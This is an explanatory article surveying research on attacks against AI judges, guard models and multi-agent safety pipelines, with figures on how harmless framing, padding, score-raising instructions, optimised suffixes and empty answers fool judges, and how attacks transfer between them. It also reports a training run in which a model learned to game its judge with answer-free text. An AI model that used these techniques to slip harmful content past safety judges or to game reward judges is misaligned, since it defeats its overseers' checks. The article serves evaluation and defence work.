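# Whether panels of AI judges and multi-agent pipelines resist jailbreak attacks

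## What AI judges, panels and pipelines are, and how they are attacked

An AI judge is a language model that scores a text, picks the better of two, or accepts or rejects one. Developers use judges to compare AI models, to supply the reward signal when training new ones, and to stop harmful requests and answers in chatbots. Judges make mistakes, and attackers write texts designed to cause them. Many developers therefore run several models together, expecting an attack that fools one to fail on another. Whether it does depends on what each model receives, what the attacker wants and how much the attacker can observe.

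### What a judge does

*Security in LLM-as-a-Judge* (Al Masoud, Anju and colleagues, 2026) represents a judge as a function, $R = P_\theta(X_n, C)$. $X_n$ is the $n$ texts being judged, and $C$ is the rest of the judge's input, namely its instructions, the scoring criteria and any worked examples. The model, with parameters $\theta$, turns these into a result $R$. The result is an absolute score or verdict for one text, usually a preference between two, and a ranking of three or more. Some judges also receive a reference answer to check the text against.

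Li, Dong and colleagues point out in *LLMs-as-Judges* (2024) that a judge can give answer A five points and answer B four, and still not choose A when it compares the two directly. Testing an attack on a judge that scores answers is therefore weak evidence of whether the attack would work on a judge that compares them.

In safety classification, a judge reads one text and gives a yes-or-no verdict. A guard model is a classifier trained for this job. It typically scores how harmful a request or reply looks on a scale from 0 to 1, and the system blocks anything above a chosen threshold. Lowering the threshold blocks more attacks but also raises the false refusal rate, which is the share of harmless requests that the system blocks.

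### Why developers use several

In a panel, several judges assess the same text in parallel and a rule combines their verdicts. By 2023, researchers had proposed using several judges to reduce bias, but only with large models that compared pairs of answers. *Replacing Judges with Juries* (Verga, Hofstätter and colleagues, 2024) argued for panels of smaller models from different families. At the time, developers mostly used a single large model, OpenAI's GPT-4, as the judge. That was expensive, and models tend to favour their own output. Verga and colleagues replaced GPT-4 with three smaller models from different companies (Command R, Claude 3 Haiku and GPT-3.5). Each model scored independently, and the panel combined the scores by voting on right-or-wrong questions and averaging on five-point scales.

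The panel came closer to human judgement than GPT-4 did. On one set of factual questions (Natural Questions), its agreement with human annotators was 0.763, against 0.627 for GPT-4, measured by Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance agreement and is 1 when agreement is perfect. On two other sets the gap was smaller, and on one of them Haiku alone did slightly better than the panel. Some of GPT-4's deficit came from its instructions, since telling it not to overthink raised its kappa on Natural Questions to 0.725. The panel's cost advantage was clearer, as its three small models together cost between a seventh and an eighth as much as GPT-4 Turbo.

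Panels have since spread to higher-stakes work. *Evaluating Multimodal LLMs for Inpatient Diagnosis* (2026) required more than 10,000 assessments of diagnostic output, too many for its medical experts. The study had models from Google, OpenAI and Anthropic score every output without showing them which system had produced it, and averaged their scores. *Vibe Coding on Trial* (2026) uses a panel to screen database code, which passes only if every judge accepts it.

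Panels pool the verdicts of several judges so that their different quirks cancel out. This works best when the errors scatter around the right answer. *ROPOLL* (Acharya, Pan and Verkhovsky, 2026) shows that a single judge with a large, consistent bias can drag an average far from the truth, and judges that share training data may also err together. An attacker adds to the problem by searching for inputs that make all the judges err in the same direction. Verga and colleagues tested judges only on ordinary answers from ordinary models, so their experiment supports using panels to evaluate answers but does not show how well panels resist attacks.

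### One harmful request, three designs

Suppose a user wants instructions that a chatbot's developer has trained it to refuse, and words the request so as to get them anyway.

In a panel, the chatbot (the answering model) writes a reply, and the system sends it to several judges at once, sometimes with the request. Each judge receives the same text plus its own instructions, and none receives the others' verdicts. The attacker writes the request and can influence the reply only through it. If the judges also receive the request, the attacker's exact words reach all of them.

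A multi-agent pipeline gives models different jobs and passes text from one to the next. *AutoDefense* (2024) is an early example. In its three-agent version, one agent works out the intention behind the content, a second infers what prompt could have produced it, and a third, the judge, gives the verdict. A coordinator carries messages between them. Each agent receives its own instructions, the coordinator's prompt and the earlier messages. *Evaluating Multi-Agent Defences Against Jailbreaking Attacks on Large Language Models* (2025) compares versions with one, two and three agents. It gives them the answering model's reply without the request, so an agent has to reconstruct the request. This keeps the attacker's wording away from the judge unless the reply repeats it, but the verdict then depends partly on what the analysing agents wrote, including their mistakes. *GuardrailAgent* (2026)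 has one agent for inputs and one for outputs, so the input agent reads the attacker's text directly.

With layered safeguards, the request and the reply must get past a series of filters, guard models and other defences. Wang, Ji and colleagues (2025), in *SoK* (the letters stand for "systematisation of knowledge", a label for survey papers), sort safeguards by whether they act before the answering model, during its computation or after it. Alotaibi and Ahmed (2026), in *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?*, built a stack of seven:

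- A likelihood filter and a simpler statistic check the raw request for improbable strings of text.
- A guard model classifies the request and the reply.
- Two probes, which are small classifiers, read the answering model's internal activations at an early and a middle layer.
- A fixed system prompt primes the answering model to refuse.
- An aggregator runs several slightly garbled copies of the request and takes a vote.

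The attacker controls the request, but one component may receive the raw text, another the model's internal state, and another a damaged copy of the request. Layering is attractive because of this variety. The variety also complicates the analysis, because a component that alters the request changes what the next one receives.

Some systems also take actions, such as running code or sending messages, and a check on the final reply can miss harm caused by those actions. *SoK* (2026), a survey of jailbreaks of AI agents, reports that a defence can suppress the unsafe final response while the agent's intermediate steps remain a problem.

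### What the attacker wants

A jailbreak is an input that gets a model to produce what its developer trained it to refuse. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), which sets out terminology published by the US standards institute NIST, classes jailbreaks as direct attacks, meaning that the attacker is the user. Prompt injection instead exploits the way an application joins outside text to its own instructions and sends both to the model through one channel. Instructions hidden in a web page or document can then take effect as if they came from the developer.

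Some attackers only need the answering model to comply, as with an unguarded chatbot. Others want a judge to pass a harmful or poor text. For example, a student might hide an instruction to the marker in a weak essay. The essay contains nothing forbidden and no answering model is involved; the attack is a prompt injection against the judge. Some papers call this "judge jailbreaking", which is unhelpful because nobody is asking the judge to produce anything harmful. Success also depends on which text the attacker can change. Al Masoud and colleagues cite experiments by Maloyan and Namiot in which attackers who could reach the judge's own instructions did 15 percentage points better, on average, than attackers who could only write the text being judged.

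To attack a guarded chatbot, a single input has to get past the guard and also draw a harmful response from the model. Wang and colleagues count an attack as successful if and only if the guard allows the interaction and the response is harmful. They therefore separate the share of attacks that pass the guard from the share that also draw out a harmful response. To see why, suppose that 60 out of 100 harmful requests get past the guard, and that 50 of the 100 would make the answering model comply if there were no guard. The attack then succeeds on between 10 and 50 requests, depending on how many belong to both groups.

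A jailbreak that works on the answering model may not fool the judge. Similarly, an attack that gets past one safeguard may not get past another. In an example from Alotaibi and Ahmed, a request is fluent enough to pass a likelihood filter, but its fluency doesn't help it get past a classifier that responds to meaning.

The grader is the person or model that decides whether an attack in an experiment succeeded in producing a harmful response. It is not part of the system under attack, although many papers also call it a "judge" and often use the same kind of model for it. In *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026), people checked 6,642 responses that an automated grader had marked as harmful and rated 1,437 of them as harmful. An attack can therefore raise its measured success rate by producing text that merely looks harmful to a model. Methods that generate thousands of candidates and keep whatever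 the grader flags are especially prone to this. Because the sample contains only flagged responses, it cannot show how many harmful ones the grader missed.

### What the attacker can observe

*The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes three levels of access to a model. The table adds a fourth case, in which the attacker cannot practise on the target.

| Access | What the attacker has | What it allows |
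|---|---|---|
| Full weights ("white box") | The model's parameters and internal states | Calculating how a change of wording would shift the verdict |
| Scores | The model's numerical output for each query | Telling a near miss from a clear failure |
| Verdicts only | The final text or label | Trial and error, usually with many more queries |
| Surrogate only | A different model | Developing the attack elsewhere and relying on transfer |

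An attack transfers when it succeeds on a model other than the one it was developed against. The model that stands in for the target during development is called the surrogate. Transfer matters for panels because it lets outsiders attack judges that only the company running them can query, and because it determines whether an input made for one judge also works on the others.

In a system of several models, it also matters whether the attacker can tell them apart. *STACK* (McKenzie, Hollinsworth and colleagues, 2025) treats this separately from access to each component. At one extreme, the attacker learns only that the system refused. In between, the attacker can see which component blocked the request. At the other extreme, the attacker can query each component on its own, as when a company offers its moderation filter as a separate service. Two products with identical safeguards can differ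 in robustness because one returns more informative refusals.

An attacker may know a defence's design without having access to it, for example knowing that three judges vote by majority but not holding the weights of any. An adaptive attack uses such knowledge and improves with feedback from the defence. A static attack is a fixed set of texts, or a generic method, that has not been adjusted to the defence. Nasr and colleagues object that most published evaluations are static, because researchers reuse collections of old jailbreaks or run a standard search algorithm on a small budget. A low success rate then shows that the defence stops those attacks, but it is poor evidence that the defence would stop someone who has studied it and has time to keep trying.

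### The question in testable form

With these distinctions, an experiment can test whether several judges are safer than one. It can measure how much the attack success rate falls against a particular attacker when developers add judges, and how many more false refusals the added judges cause.

A success rate needs a stated unit because it can mean either the share of attempts that succeed or the share of harmful requests on which at least one attempt succeeds. These two rates can differ widely. An attack that works one time in twenty will succeed on about 87% of requests if the attacker gets forty independent tries at each.

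Alotaibi and Ahmed's measurements show that a guard model's effectiveness depends on the attacker, so a figure for one attacker alone would be misleading. They deliberately used a small, weakly protected answering model, Vicuna-7B, because they could only study how defences fail together if the defences sometimes failed. Against a search that evolved better and better wordings, the guard model alone cut the attack success rate from 0.74 to 0.03. When another AI model attacked by rewriting its own prompts, the success rate against the same guard was 0.19, even though that attacker had a thirtieth of the search budget.

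Alotaibi and Ahmed set every adjustable threshold so that its component blocked 1% of a collection of general instructions, but the assembled stack refused 83% of harmless test requests. A calculation from the separate components had predicted 60%. Many harmless requests in benchmarks of this kind are deliberately written to resemble harmful ones, so ordinary users would probably meet fewer refusals. Still, a system that refused everything would have an attack success rate of zero, so a claim of robustness can't be judged without the false refusal rate.

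## Testing each judge alone

A test of a panel has to start by measuring each judge's own error rate on the same texts, with and without the attack. If a text designed to fool one judge also gets past a second, the attack may have had nothing to do with the second verdict, because that judge might miss 40% of harmful texts anyway. Similarly, a panel that catches 97% of harmful texts is a large improvement if its best member catches 85% alone, but no improvement if one member already catches 97%.

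People first label a set of texts as harmful or harmless. The tester runs each judge on these texts and counts its errors, then adds harmless framing to the harmful texts and counts how many of its verdicts change. Finally, an attacker searches for inputs that fool that particular judge.

Much of the evidence comes from researchers checking whether they could trust the graders in jailbreak experiments. Developers use the same models as judges in live systems, so the error rates are informative there too.

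### Errors on unaltered text

Precision is the share of the texts a judge flags that are harmful. Recall is the share of the harmful texts that it flags. A judge with low recall lets attacks through, and one with low precision raises false alarms.

In *How Reliable Is Your Jailbreak Judge?*, Gao (2026) measured both on 596 model responses from HarmBench, a public benchmark of harmful requests. Three people had labelled each response, and about 270 were harmful by majority vote. One of the four judges was a classifier that HarmBench's developers had trained for this job. The others were small general chat models that Gao instructed to grade the responses. The last column below is calculated from Gao's other figures.

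| Judge | Precision | Recall | Share of the 596 responses flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| HarmBench classifier | 0.835 | 0.974 | 53% |
| Phi-3.5-mini | 0.810 | 0.648 | 36% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.940 | 0.174 | 8% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 0.889 | 0.059 | 3% |

The human figure is 45%. An experiment could therefore have reported an attack success rate of 3% or 53% for the same responses, depending on which of these models graded them.

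Gao recommends multiplying a reported success rate by the grader's precision. That works for the classifier (53% becomes 44%) because its recall is close to 1. It does nothing for Qwen2.5-7B, whose problem is missed harm. With both figures in hand, one can correct for both:

$$\text{true rate} = \text{flagged rate} \times \frac{\text{precision}}{\text{recall}}$$

This is exact on the labelled sample. On other texts it holds only if precision and recall stay the same, and precision usually won't, because it depends on how common harmful texts are. The classifier flagged about 16% of the harmless responses, but its precision was still 0.835 because nearly half the sample was harmful. If one response in twenty were harmful, the same error rates would give a precision of about 0.24, so about three in four flags would be false alarms. Anyone choosing a judge for a live system therefore needs its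 false positive rate, the share of harmless texts it flags.

Gao's comparison has two limitations. HarmBench's developers built the set it used to validate their own classifier, and on a different set of expert-labelled responses, *JailbreakBench* (2024) found that the classifier agreed with the experts only 78.3% of the time. Gao also did not tune the chat models' instructions, so some of their low recall may come from the wording.

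The labels also have to follow the policy the system will enforce. *Safety is Contextual, LLM-Judges Are Not* (Alloula, Licini and colleagues, 2026) gave 13 judges new context and changed definitions of safety. The judges could learn from new information, but they were unlikely to change their verdicts when the definition differed from what they already treated as unsafe. A developer with an unusual policy can't assume that judges will apply it just because it is in their instructions.

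### Harmless framing

Gao next took the harmful responses each judge had correctly flagged and added harmless text around them, leaving the harmful part unchanged. The added text was a refusal sentence, friendly small talk, a stated educational purpose or a fictional scene. At least one of the four changed the verdict on 57% of the responses Phi-3.5-mini had flagged, 83% for Qwen2.5-7B and 100% for Qwen2.5-3B. The refusal sentence alone changed 39% to 88% of verdicts, depending on the judge.

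The trained classifier changed its verdict in only 3.4% of cases. Gao then used the classifier's probabilities to search a fixed library for the best framing, which fooled the classifier in 1 of 15 cases (6.7%). Two people checked 80 of the changed verdicts across the study and found that all 80 responses still contained the harmful content.

Some of these samples are very small. The 100% figure is based on only 16 responses, because Qwen2.5-3B initially detected only that many. One success in 15 is consistent with a true rate from nearly zero to about 32%. Still, the gap between the classifier and the chat models is much too large to be due to chance.

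In *Style Over Substance*, Zhou, Ye and colleagues (2026) found that resistance to framing varied widely among both trained classifiers and chat models in a set of newer judges. They added nine fixed framings to 600 responses, half of them harmful and half refusals, and ran eight judges for under $10. Among the general chat models, a refusal sentence followed by a hypothetical framing changed 19.9% of GPT-4o-mini's correct detections but only 0.4% of Claude Haiku 4.5's. Among the trained guards, Meta's Llama Guard 4 missed 12.3% of the harmful responses it had previously caught when an educational framing preceded them, while no framing moved gpt-oss-safeguard-20b by more than 1.2%.

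The judge's instructions mattered as much as the model. GPT-4o-mini's original instructions already included a warning that a refusal followed by harmful detail was unsafe. Shorter instructions to ignore tone and framing and grade only the content cut the 19.9% to 1.7%. A result for GPT-4o-mini as a judge is therefore incomplete without the prompt.

Zhou and colleagues also measured how often a judge's verdict changes when it receives the same text again. DeepSeek-Chat's verdict changed on 4.8% of responses, and no framing changed more than 3.5% of its verdicts, so the changes under framing could all be noise. GPT-4o-mini's rate was 0.5%, far below the effect of the framing. Querying it three times and taking the majority barely helped. The framing still changed 18.2% of its verdicts, because repeated queries average out random errors and this error was mostly systematic.

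Judges that resist short additions to a response can still be fooled by longer ones. In *Know Thy Judge*, Eiras, Zemour and colleagues (2025) tested four trained safety judges on 100 human-labelled responses, half of them harmful. They had another model rewrite the responses in different styles, and separately added harmless answers before or after the originals. The table gives the share of harmful responses that each judge missed.

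| Judge | Original | Rewritten as a story | Harmless text after | Harmless text before and after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HarmBench classifier | 0.12 | 0.36 | 0.24 | 0.12 |
| ShieldGemma | 0.50 | 0.70 | 0.28 | 0.90 |
| LLaMA Guard 3 | 0.04 | 0.02 | 0.08 | 0.28 |
| WildGuard | 0.02 | 0.12 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

WildGuard was the best judge on the original texts, but it labeled every padded text safe, the worst result of any judge. A developer who picked a judge by its accuracy on clean text would have picked the one that was easiest to fool. The HarmBench classifier seems robust here, as it did in Gao's test, but its miss rate rose from 0.12 to 0.94 when Eiras and colleagues lengthened the padding.

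The HarmBench classifier missed three times as many harmful responses after they were rewritten as stories, although the rewrites were not designed to fool anyone. A human annotator who labelled the rewritten responses from scratch agreed with the original labels in every case. Ordinary variation in style can therefore look like a successful attack unless the tester measures it separately.

### An attacker who searches

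Framing of this kind is a static attack. In the last step, Gao gave an attacker the HarmBench classifier's weights and let it search for a short string to add to each harmful response. The search ran for at most 50 steps, a small number for this method. It changed the verdict on 21 of 30 responses that the classifier had confidently flagged (70%, with a 95% interval of 54% to 86%), and successful searches took 21 steps on average.

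Each kind of judge in Gao's study had a weakness. The classifier resisted harmless framing but failed against a white-box attack, in which the attacker had enough access to the model to calculate what to change. The chat models failed against a single sentence that an attacker could use without that access. Gao did not run the white-box attack on the chat models, so the study does not show which kind of judge resists it better.

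A larger comparison, *LLMs Cannot Reliably Judge (Yet?)* (Li, Xu and colleagues, 2025), also found no safe type of judge. Its benchmark, RobustJudge, covers 15 attacks, 8 defences and 13 models. The judges rate work such as translations, summaries and code, and the attacker submits poor work and wants a better mark. Across seven attacks, the success rate averaged 75.6% against general-purpose judges and 75.5% against models trained to judge. Attacks on JudgeLM-13B, the most resistant model by this measure, had an average success rate of 62%, but the rate ranged from 27% to 96% depending on the attack.

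For judges that give scores, RobustJudge counts an attack as successful if the score rises at all, after allowing for any change in the quality of the text. Attacks succeeded against GPT-5 83% of the time by this measure, but moved its score by only about one point out of ten on average. Whether a shift of that size matters depends on the system's pass mark.

More elaborate attacks were not always stronger. The best attack overall was a fixed combination of several known prompt injection techniques, with no search and no feedback from the judge. Methods that optimise against a model's weights did poorly, partly because each had a limited budget and some ran on a surrogate instead of the target. A low success rate for a sophisticated method is weak evidence of safety unless the tester has also tried simple ones.

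The judge's instructions again made a large difference. One injection succeeded against Mistral-7B in 37.5% of comparisons under a plain prompt and 96.3% under a more detailed one from a popular benchmark. Li and colleagues then adjusted the prompt piece by piece against that injection, using a different judge and a single language pair. With the resulting prompt, Mistral-7B's failure rate fell to 14.2%. It still failed 38.3% of the time against the combined attack, so a prompt tuned against one attack can give less protection from another.

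The defences that blocked many attacks also disrupted the judging of honest submissions. In the translation tests, attacks succeeded about 60% of the time with no defence. Breaking the input into unusual fragments cut the success rate to 17%, but preserved only 30% of the judge's normal behaviour on honest submissions. Using another model to detect attacks cut the rate to 27%, but rejected a third of honest submissions. Defences that only reinforced the judge's instructions did almost no harm to normal judging, but stopped almost no attacks. None of these tests involved an attacker who knew which defence was in place.

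### When the source of the text changes

A judge's error rate also depends on which model wrote the text and which attack produced it. HarmBench validated its classifier on one mixture of responses, and a new victim model or attack method can produce responses that look quite different.

*A Coin Flip for Safety* tested this with four trained judges, four open-weight victim models and five ways of eliciting harmful responses, from plain requests to automated searches. The researchers compared accuracy on 2,746 of their human-labelled responses, balanced so that half the responses for each combination of model and method were harmful. Guessing would therefore be right 50% of the time. The HarmBench classifier was right about 45% of the time on Llama-3.1-8B's responses to plain requests, and 58% on those of a larger model, Gemma-27B. In Gao's test, the same classifier was right 90% of the time.

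Moving the threshold would not have made the judges reliable. JailJudge, another of the four, scored a harmful response from Llama-3.1-8B above a harmless one between 48% and 64% of the time, depending on the attack. This ranking is almost random, so no threshold could separate the harmful responses from the harmless ones.

This was a hard sample, though, because it included only responses that another judge had flagged, so it had few obvious refusals. Accuracy over all responses would probably be much higher. The figures are more relevant to a system in which a second judge reviews whatever the first one flags, since the second judge then sees responses selected in the same way.

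False alarms add up quickly under Best-of-N, one of the five methods, which makes up to 10,000 slightly altered attempts at each request. If the judge wrongly flags one harmless response in a thousand, and its errors are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm is 63% after 1,000 attempts, and a false alarm is practically certain after 10,000. In one comparison, Best-of-N had the highest success rate of the methods tested, but after correction for the judge's precision it had the lowest.

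Another method, GCG-REINFORCE, uses the judge's verdict to steer its search. Human ratings of how harmful the responses were did not consistently increase over the course of the attacks, which suggests that the searches were partly exploiting quirks of the judge rather than finding more harmful responses. The researchers recommend collecting several flagged responses for each request before counting the jailbreak as successful, because a single flag from Best-of-N is poor evidence.

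Those experiments rewarded the search for a verdict of "harmful", so it accumulated false alarms. Someone attacking a live filter wants a verdict of "safe", so the same kind of search would accumulate missed detections. If the judge returns its score to users, an attacker can use that score to guide the search.

### Approving answers that contain nothing

Judges that check correctness have a similar problem, even when they can see the right answer. Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025) came across it when a training run collapsed (*One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge*). The model in training had learned to write only a few words announcing a solution, and the judge kept marking this as correct.

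They tested ten inputs of this type on judges with access to a reference answer. Some were punctuation marks or a blank space, and others were stock phrases that introduce an answer without giving one. Since none contained an answer, every approval was an error. On average across five question sets, GPT-4o approved 14.6% of the inputs, Claude 4 Sonnet 12.4% and Qwen2.5-72B 66.8%. In the worst combination of input and question set, the rates were 54%, 58% and 91%.

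Qwen2.5-72B agreed almost perfectly with people on ordinary answers, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.88 compared with 0.90 for GPT-4o. Agreement on ordinary answers therefore gave almost no indication of whether a judge would approve empty ones. Model size didn't predict this either, since the much smaller Qwen2.5-7B approved only 12.6% of the empty answers.

Zhao and colleagues propose extra training data as a defence. They took 20,000 worked solutions, cut each one off after its first sentence, and labelled the fragments as wrong. They added these to 160,000 existing examples and trained two new judges on the combined set. The 7-billion-parameter version approved 0.1% of the empty answers on average and 2.9% in the worst case, and still had a kappa of 0.90 with human judgement. The training fragments did not include any of the ten test inputs.

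Most of that improvement came without the new fragments. An earlier judge, trained from the same base model on only the original 160,000 examples, already approved just 1.1% on average. The fragments helped mainly with the worst case, which had been 11.5%. The retrained judges resist this type of empty answer, but nobody searched for new inputs that would fool them, so it remains open how they would fare against someone who did.

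Simpler remedies gave uneven results. Having the judge reason first and then taking the majority of five verdicts lowered the error rate for Qwen2.5-72B from 66.8% to 50.9%, but raised it for Qwen2.5-7B from 12.6% to 40.4%. The experiment changed both at once, so its results don't separate their effects. Leaving the question out of the prompt, so that the judge saw only the response and the reference answer, cut Qwen2.5-72B's approval rate on school mathematics from 87.6% to zero. The rate fell only from 62.3% to 50.1% on general reasoning questions, where a judge often needs to see the question.

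### Scoring one text or comparing two

The claim that scores are easier to manipulate than comparisons goes back to Raina, Liusie and Gales (2024), in *Is LLM-as-a-Judge Robust?*. They searched for a short phrase that would improve a judge's assessment of any text it was attached to. When a small model scored summaries out of five, adding a four-word phrase raised the average score from 3.73 to 4.74. For chatbot replies, the average rose from 2.93 to 4.63. When the same model compared two texts, the best phrases raised the altered text's average chance of winning from 50% to between 51% and 57%.

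Raina and colleagues argue that a judge is harder to fool when it compares texts than when it scores them one at a time. To fool a scoring judge, the attacker needs a phrase that produces a high score when added to most texts. To fool a comparing judge, the phrase has to make most texts beat most rival texts, which the attacker doesn't control. They also ran every comparison in both orders and averaged the results, so a phrase could not win by exploiting a preference for whichever text came first. Comparing every pair of $N$ texts in both orders takes $N(N-1)$ queries, while scoring each text takes only $N$.

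Later work only partly supports this finding. RobustJudge's strongest attack succeeded 94.6% of the time against judges that score answers and 51.1% of the time against judges that compare them. But an attack on scoring counts as a success if it raises the score at all, while an attack on comparison succeeds only if the judge picks a deliberately poor answer over a good one. The comparison figure also includes cases the judge would have got wrong without an attack. The two percentages therefore don't show which format is safer.

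For changes of style, the result is reversed. In *Pairwise or Pointwise?*, Tripathi, Wadhwa and colleagues (2025) recorded which of two answers a judge preferred, then rewrote the losing answer to sound more assertive, more wordy or more flattering. The judge's preference switched in about 35% of direct comparisons, but only 9% of the time when it scored the answers separately. In another test, they gave judges pairs of answers that followed instructions equally well. Separate scores were tied at least 85% of the time, while judges making a direct comparison declared a tie at most 7% of the time, even though they were allowed to.

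Comparing two answers pushes the judge to find a difference, so a small and irrelevant one can decide the outcome. *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026) found the same pattern without any attack. GPT-4o-mini's average scores for two sets of answers differed by only 0.19 points out of ten, but it still picked winners when it compared answers directly, and its choices were often unstable.

These findings are compatible because the attacks differ: a meaningless phrase that has to work everywhere works better against judges that give scores, while a change of tone works better against judges that compare answers. An attacker who can tailor the input to a particular pair of answers also does well against comparisons. Maloyan, Ashinov and Namiot (2025), in *Investigating the Vulnerability of LLM-as-a-Judge Architectures to Prompt-Injection Attacks*, used the judge's output probabilities to optimise an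 addition to one of two answers, and changed the verdict of two small models in 31% and 32% of attempts. Random text of the same length changed it in 1.2% and 1.5%, and the successful additions with their tokens shuffled did so in about 3%, which rules out that any extra text would have had the same effect. The experiment did not swap the order of the answers, so it doesn't show whether averaging over both orders would have helped.

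A developer who needs a ranking can use either comparisons or absolute verdicts. A safety filter usually has nothing to compare a text with, so only the results for absolute verdicts apply to it.

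## Testing whether an attack on one judge works on another

An attacker whose text fools one judge still has to get it past the others on the panel. One way to test this is to give judge B the texts that fooled judge A and count how many also fool B. That count alone can mislead, because B may have passed those texts through ordinary error, or may be fooled by even the crudest hidden instruction.

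### Building a transfer table

To tell these explanations apart, a tester needs to measure four rates for judge B, all on the same underlying texts and with the same definition of success.

| What judge B receives | What the rate measures |
|---|---|
| The original text | B's ordinary errors |
| The text with a simple attack that nobody tuned to any judge | Weaknesses an attacker can exploit without a search |
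| The text with an attack optimised on judge A | Transfer |
| The text with an attack optimised on judge B | What an attacker with direct access to B can achieve |

Suppose B wrongly passes 10% of harmful texts with no attack, 40% with a simple attack, 45% with an attack optimised on A, and 80% with an attack optimised on B itself. A paper could truthfully report a transfer rate of 45%. But the simple attack already gets 40%, so the search on A added only five points, while a search on B would have added forty. Writing $F_B$ for the rate of the fixed, simple text, $T_{A \to B}$ for the transferred attack and $D_B$ for the direct attack, the share of the search's benefit that carries over is

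$$\frac{T_{A \to B} - F_B}{D_B - F_B}$$

which is one eighth in this example. A value near 1 means that a surrogate is almost as useful to the attacker as the real judge. A value near zero means that the search mostly found quirks of A. The ratio becomes unstable when the direct attack barely beats the simple one, so it should accompany the four rates and not replace them.

The transfer rate also depends on which attacks the tester passes on to B. Suppose an attacker makes 100 attempts on judge A, 60 succeed, and 30 of those 60 also fool B. The transfer rate is 50% among attacks that worked on A, but 30% of all attempts fooled both judges. The 50% is relevant to an attacker who can test each text on A before submitting it. The 30% is more relevant to the designer of a panel in which an attack must fool both A and B. Papers report both kinds of figure as "transfer".

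The searches on A and B also need the same budget, because a weak direct attack on B makes transfer from A look strong by comparison. Three judges require six transfer rates, one for each ordered pair, because an attack may transfer more easily from A to B than from B to A.

### Transfer or a shared weakness?

Maloyan and Namiot (2025), in *Adversarial Attacks on LLM-as-a-Judge Systems*, give enough figures to fill most of such a table. They attacked three open-weight judges (two sizes of Gemma 3 and a small Llama 3.2) and two that they call frontier models, GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus. The judges assessed chat answers, search answers and code across four tasks, with 50 texts each. An attack succeeded if it moved a score by at least two points or changed which answer the judge preferred.

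Maloyan and Namiot's simplest attack, a plain instruction to give a high score, succeeded 61.4% of the time on the open judges. They then took cases in which an attack had fooled one open judge and ran them on the other open judges, where the plain instruction succeeded 62.6% of the time. They call this high transferability. However, they gave every judge the same instruction, without tuning it to any of them, so the 62.6% is essentially a second measurement of how often open judges obey it. Two more elaborate attacks, also made without searching against a particular judge, gave similar results. One succeeded 50.6% of the time directly and 50.5% on transfer, and the other succeeded 61.0% of the time in both tests.

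The fourth attack can test transfer properly. It used a genetic algorithm, which repeatedly varies and recombines candidate texts and keeps those that do best according to the judge's feedback. The next table compares its transfer rates with its direct rates and with the plain instruction's rates on the same group of judges.

| Optimised on → run on | Plain instruction | Optimised attack, transferred | Optimised attack, direct |
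|---|---|---|---|
| Open → open | 61.4% | 58.3% | 68.1% |
| Frontier → open | 61.4% | 52.1% | 68.1% |
| Open → frontier | 31.1% | 35.2% | 44.3% |
| Frontier → frontier | 31.1% | 31.8% | 44.3% |

The search beat the plain one-sentence instruction by 7 to 13 points on the judge it targeted, but most of that advantage disappeared on other judges. Attacks found on one open judge and used on another did slightly worse than the plain instruction. Attacks transferred from open to frontier judges did 4 points better, about a third of the direct search's 13-point gain, but that difference is within the margin of error Maloyan and Namiot give.

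Maloyan and Namiot interpret the low transfer from open to frontier judges as a sign of fundamental differences between the two groups. The last column suggests a simpler explanation, that frontier judges were harder to fool by any method. Transfer was 86% of the direct rate on the target group between open judges, 79% from open to frontier, 77% from frontier to open and 72% between frontier judges. These percentages are much closer together than the raw rates.

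Only attacks that had worked on the source judge were tried on the next one, which would tend to raise the transfer rates. The open group pools two Gemma models with Llama, which hides whether attacks transferred mainly within the Gemma family. The plain instruction succeeded on open judges 62.6% of the time when the cases came from other open judges, but only 45.3% when they came from frontier judges. The paper does not explain this difference, which is surprising because cases that had fooled GPT-4 should, if anything, fool open judges more easily. Gaps of a few points are therefore weak evidence. GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus are also several generations old, so the percentages are a poor guide to current judges, although the comparison is still the right one to make.

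A weakness that judges share is at least as dangerous to a panel as an attack that transfers between them, and may be worse because the attacker needs neither a surrogate model nor a search for an attack. *Can You Trick the Grader?* (2025) gives an example that involves no instructions to the judge. Adding persuasive language to incorrect solutions in six sets of mathematics problems raised judges' scores by up to 8% on average. Warning the judges about persuasion did not remove the effect. Larger models were not much better at resisting it, so replacing a panel's small judges with large ones would have helped little.

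But judges are not equally vulnerable to every attack. Maloyan and Namiot describe a public competition on the data science site Kaggle, in which entrants wrote essays meant to make AI judges disagree as much as possible. To win, an entry had to raise some judges' scores without changing the others. Nearly all the effective entries contained explicit instructions about the score, so even a crude attack can make a panel's judges disagree.

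Testing only with fixed texts, without also attacking each judge directly, can make judges look safer than they are. *AdvJudge-Zero* (2025) searched for short inputs that would change a judge's verdict from "no" to "yes", drawing candidates from that judge's predictions of what text comes next. It tested six judges from the Qwen, Llama and Gemma families. False positive rates exceeded 90% in 22 of 24 combinations of judge and question set, compared with 54% to 72% for an earlier curated baseline.

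### Universal suffixes

Most research on transfer concerns attacks that try to get harmful answers from chatbots. In 2023, Zou and colleagues introduced Greedy Coordinate Gradient (GCG), which uses a model's gradients to find a string of text that, when added to a harmful request, makes the model more likely to comply. Researchers call such a string universal if it works on many requests, but a universal string may not transfer to other models.

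*Stronger Universal and Transferable Attacks by Suppressing Refusals* found that some attack strings optimised on a single open model, for a single request, also worked on other requests and other models. Under 10% of the strings found did so. Researchers had usually optimised a string against several models and many requests at once to get this effect. A refined method that also suppressed the model's tendency to refuse reached transfer success rates of 90% on GPT-3.5-Turbo, 86% on GPT-4o-mini and 76% on GPT-4o.

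An average transfer rate can be low while the danger is high, because an attacker with fifty strings needs only one that works. The attacker still has to find that string, either by trying them all on the target or by screening them on other models first. A tester should therefore report the average success rate across all the attacks and the best attack's success rate on new texts. Testing the best of fifty attacks on the same texts used to select it would exaggerate its success.

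Other researchers have had much less success transferring attacks between models. Angell, Brinkmann and He (2025), in *Jailbreak Strength and Model Similarity Predict Transferability*, describe transfer as inconsistent and unpredictable, especially when the target has had heavy safety training. They cite two 2024 papers that reported failures to transfer: *Universal Adversarial Triggers Are Not Universal* by Meade, Patel and Reddy, and *Failures to Find Transferable Image Jailbreaks Between Vision-Language Models* by Schaeffer, Valentine and colleagues. The second concerns attacks hidden in images, so it is weaker evidence about judges that only read text.

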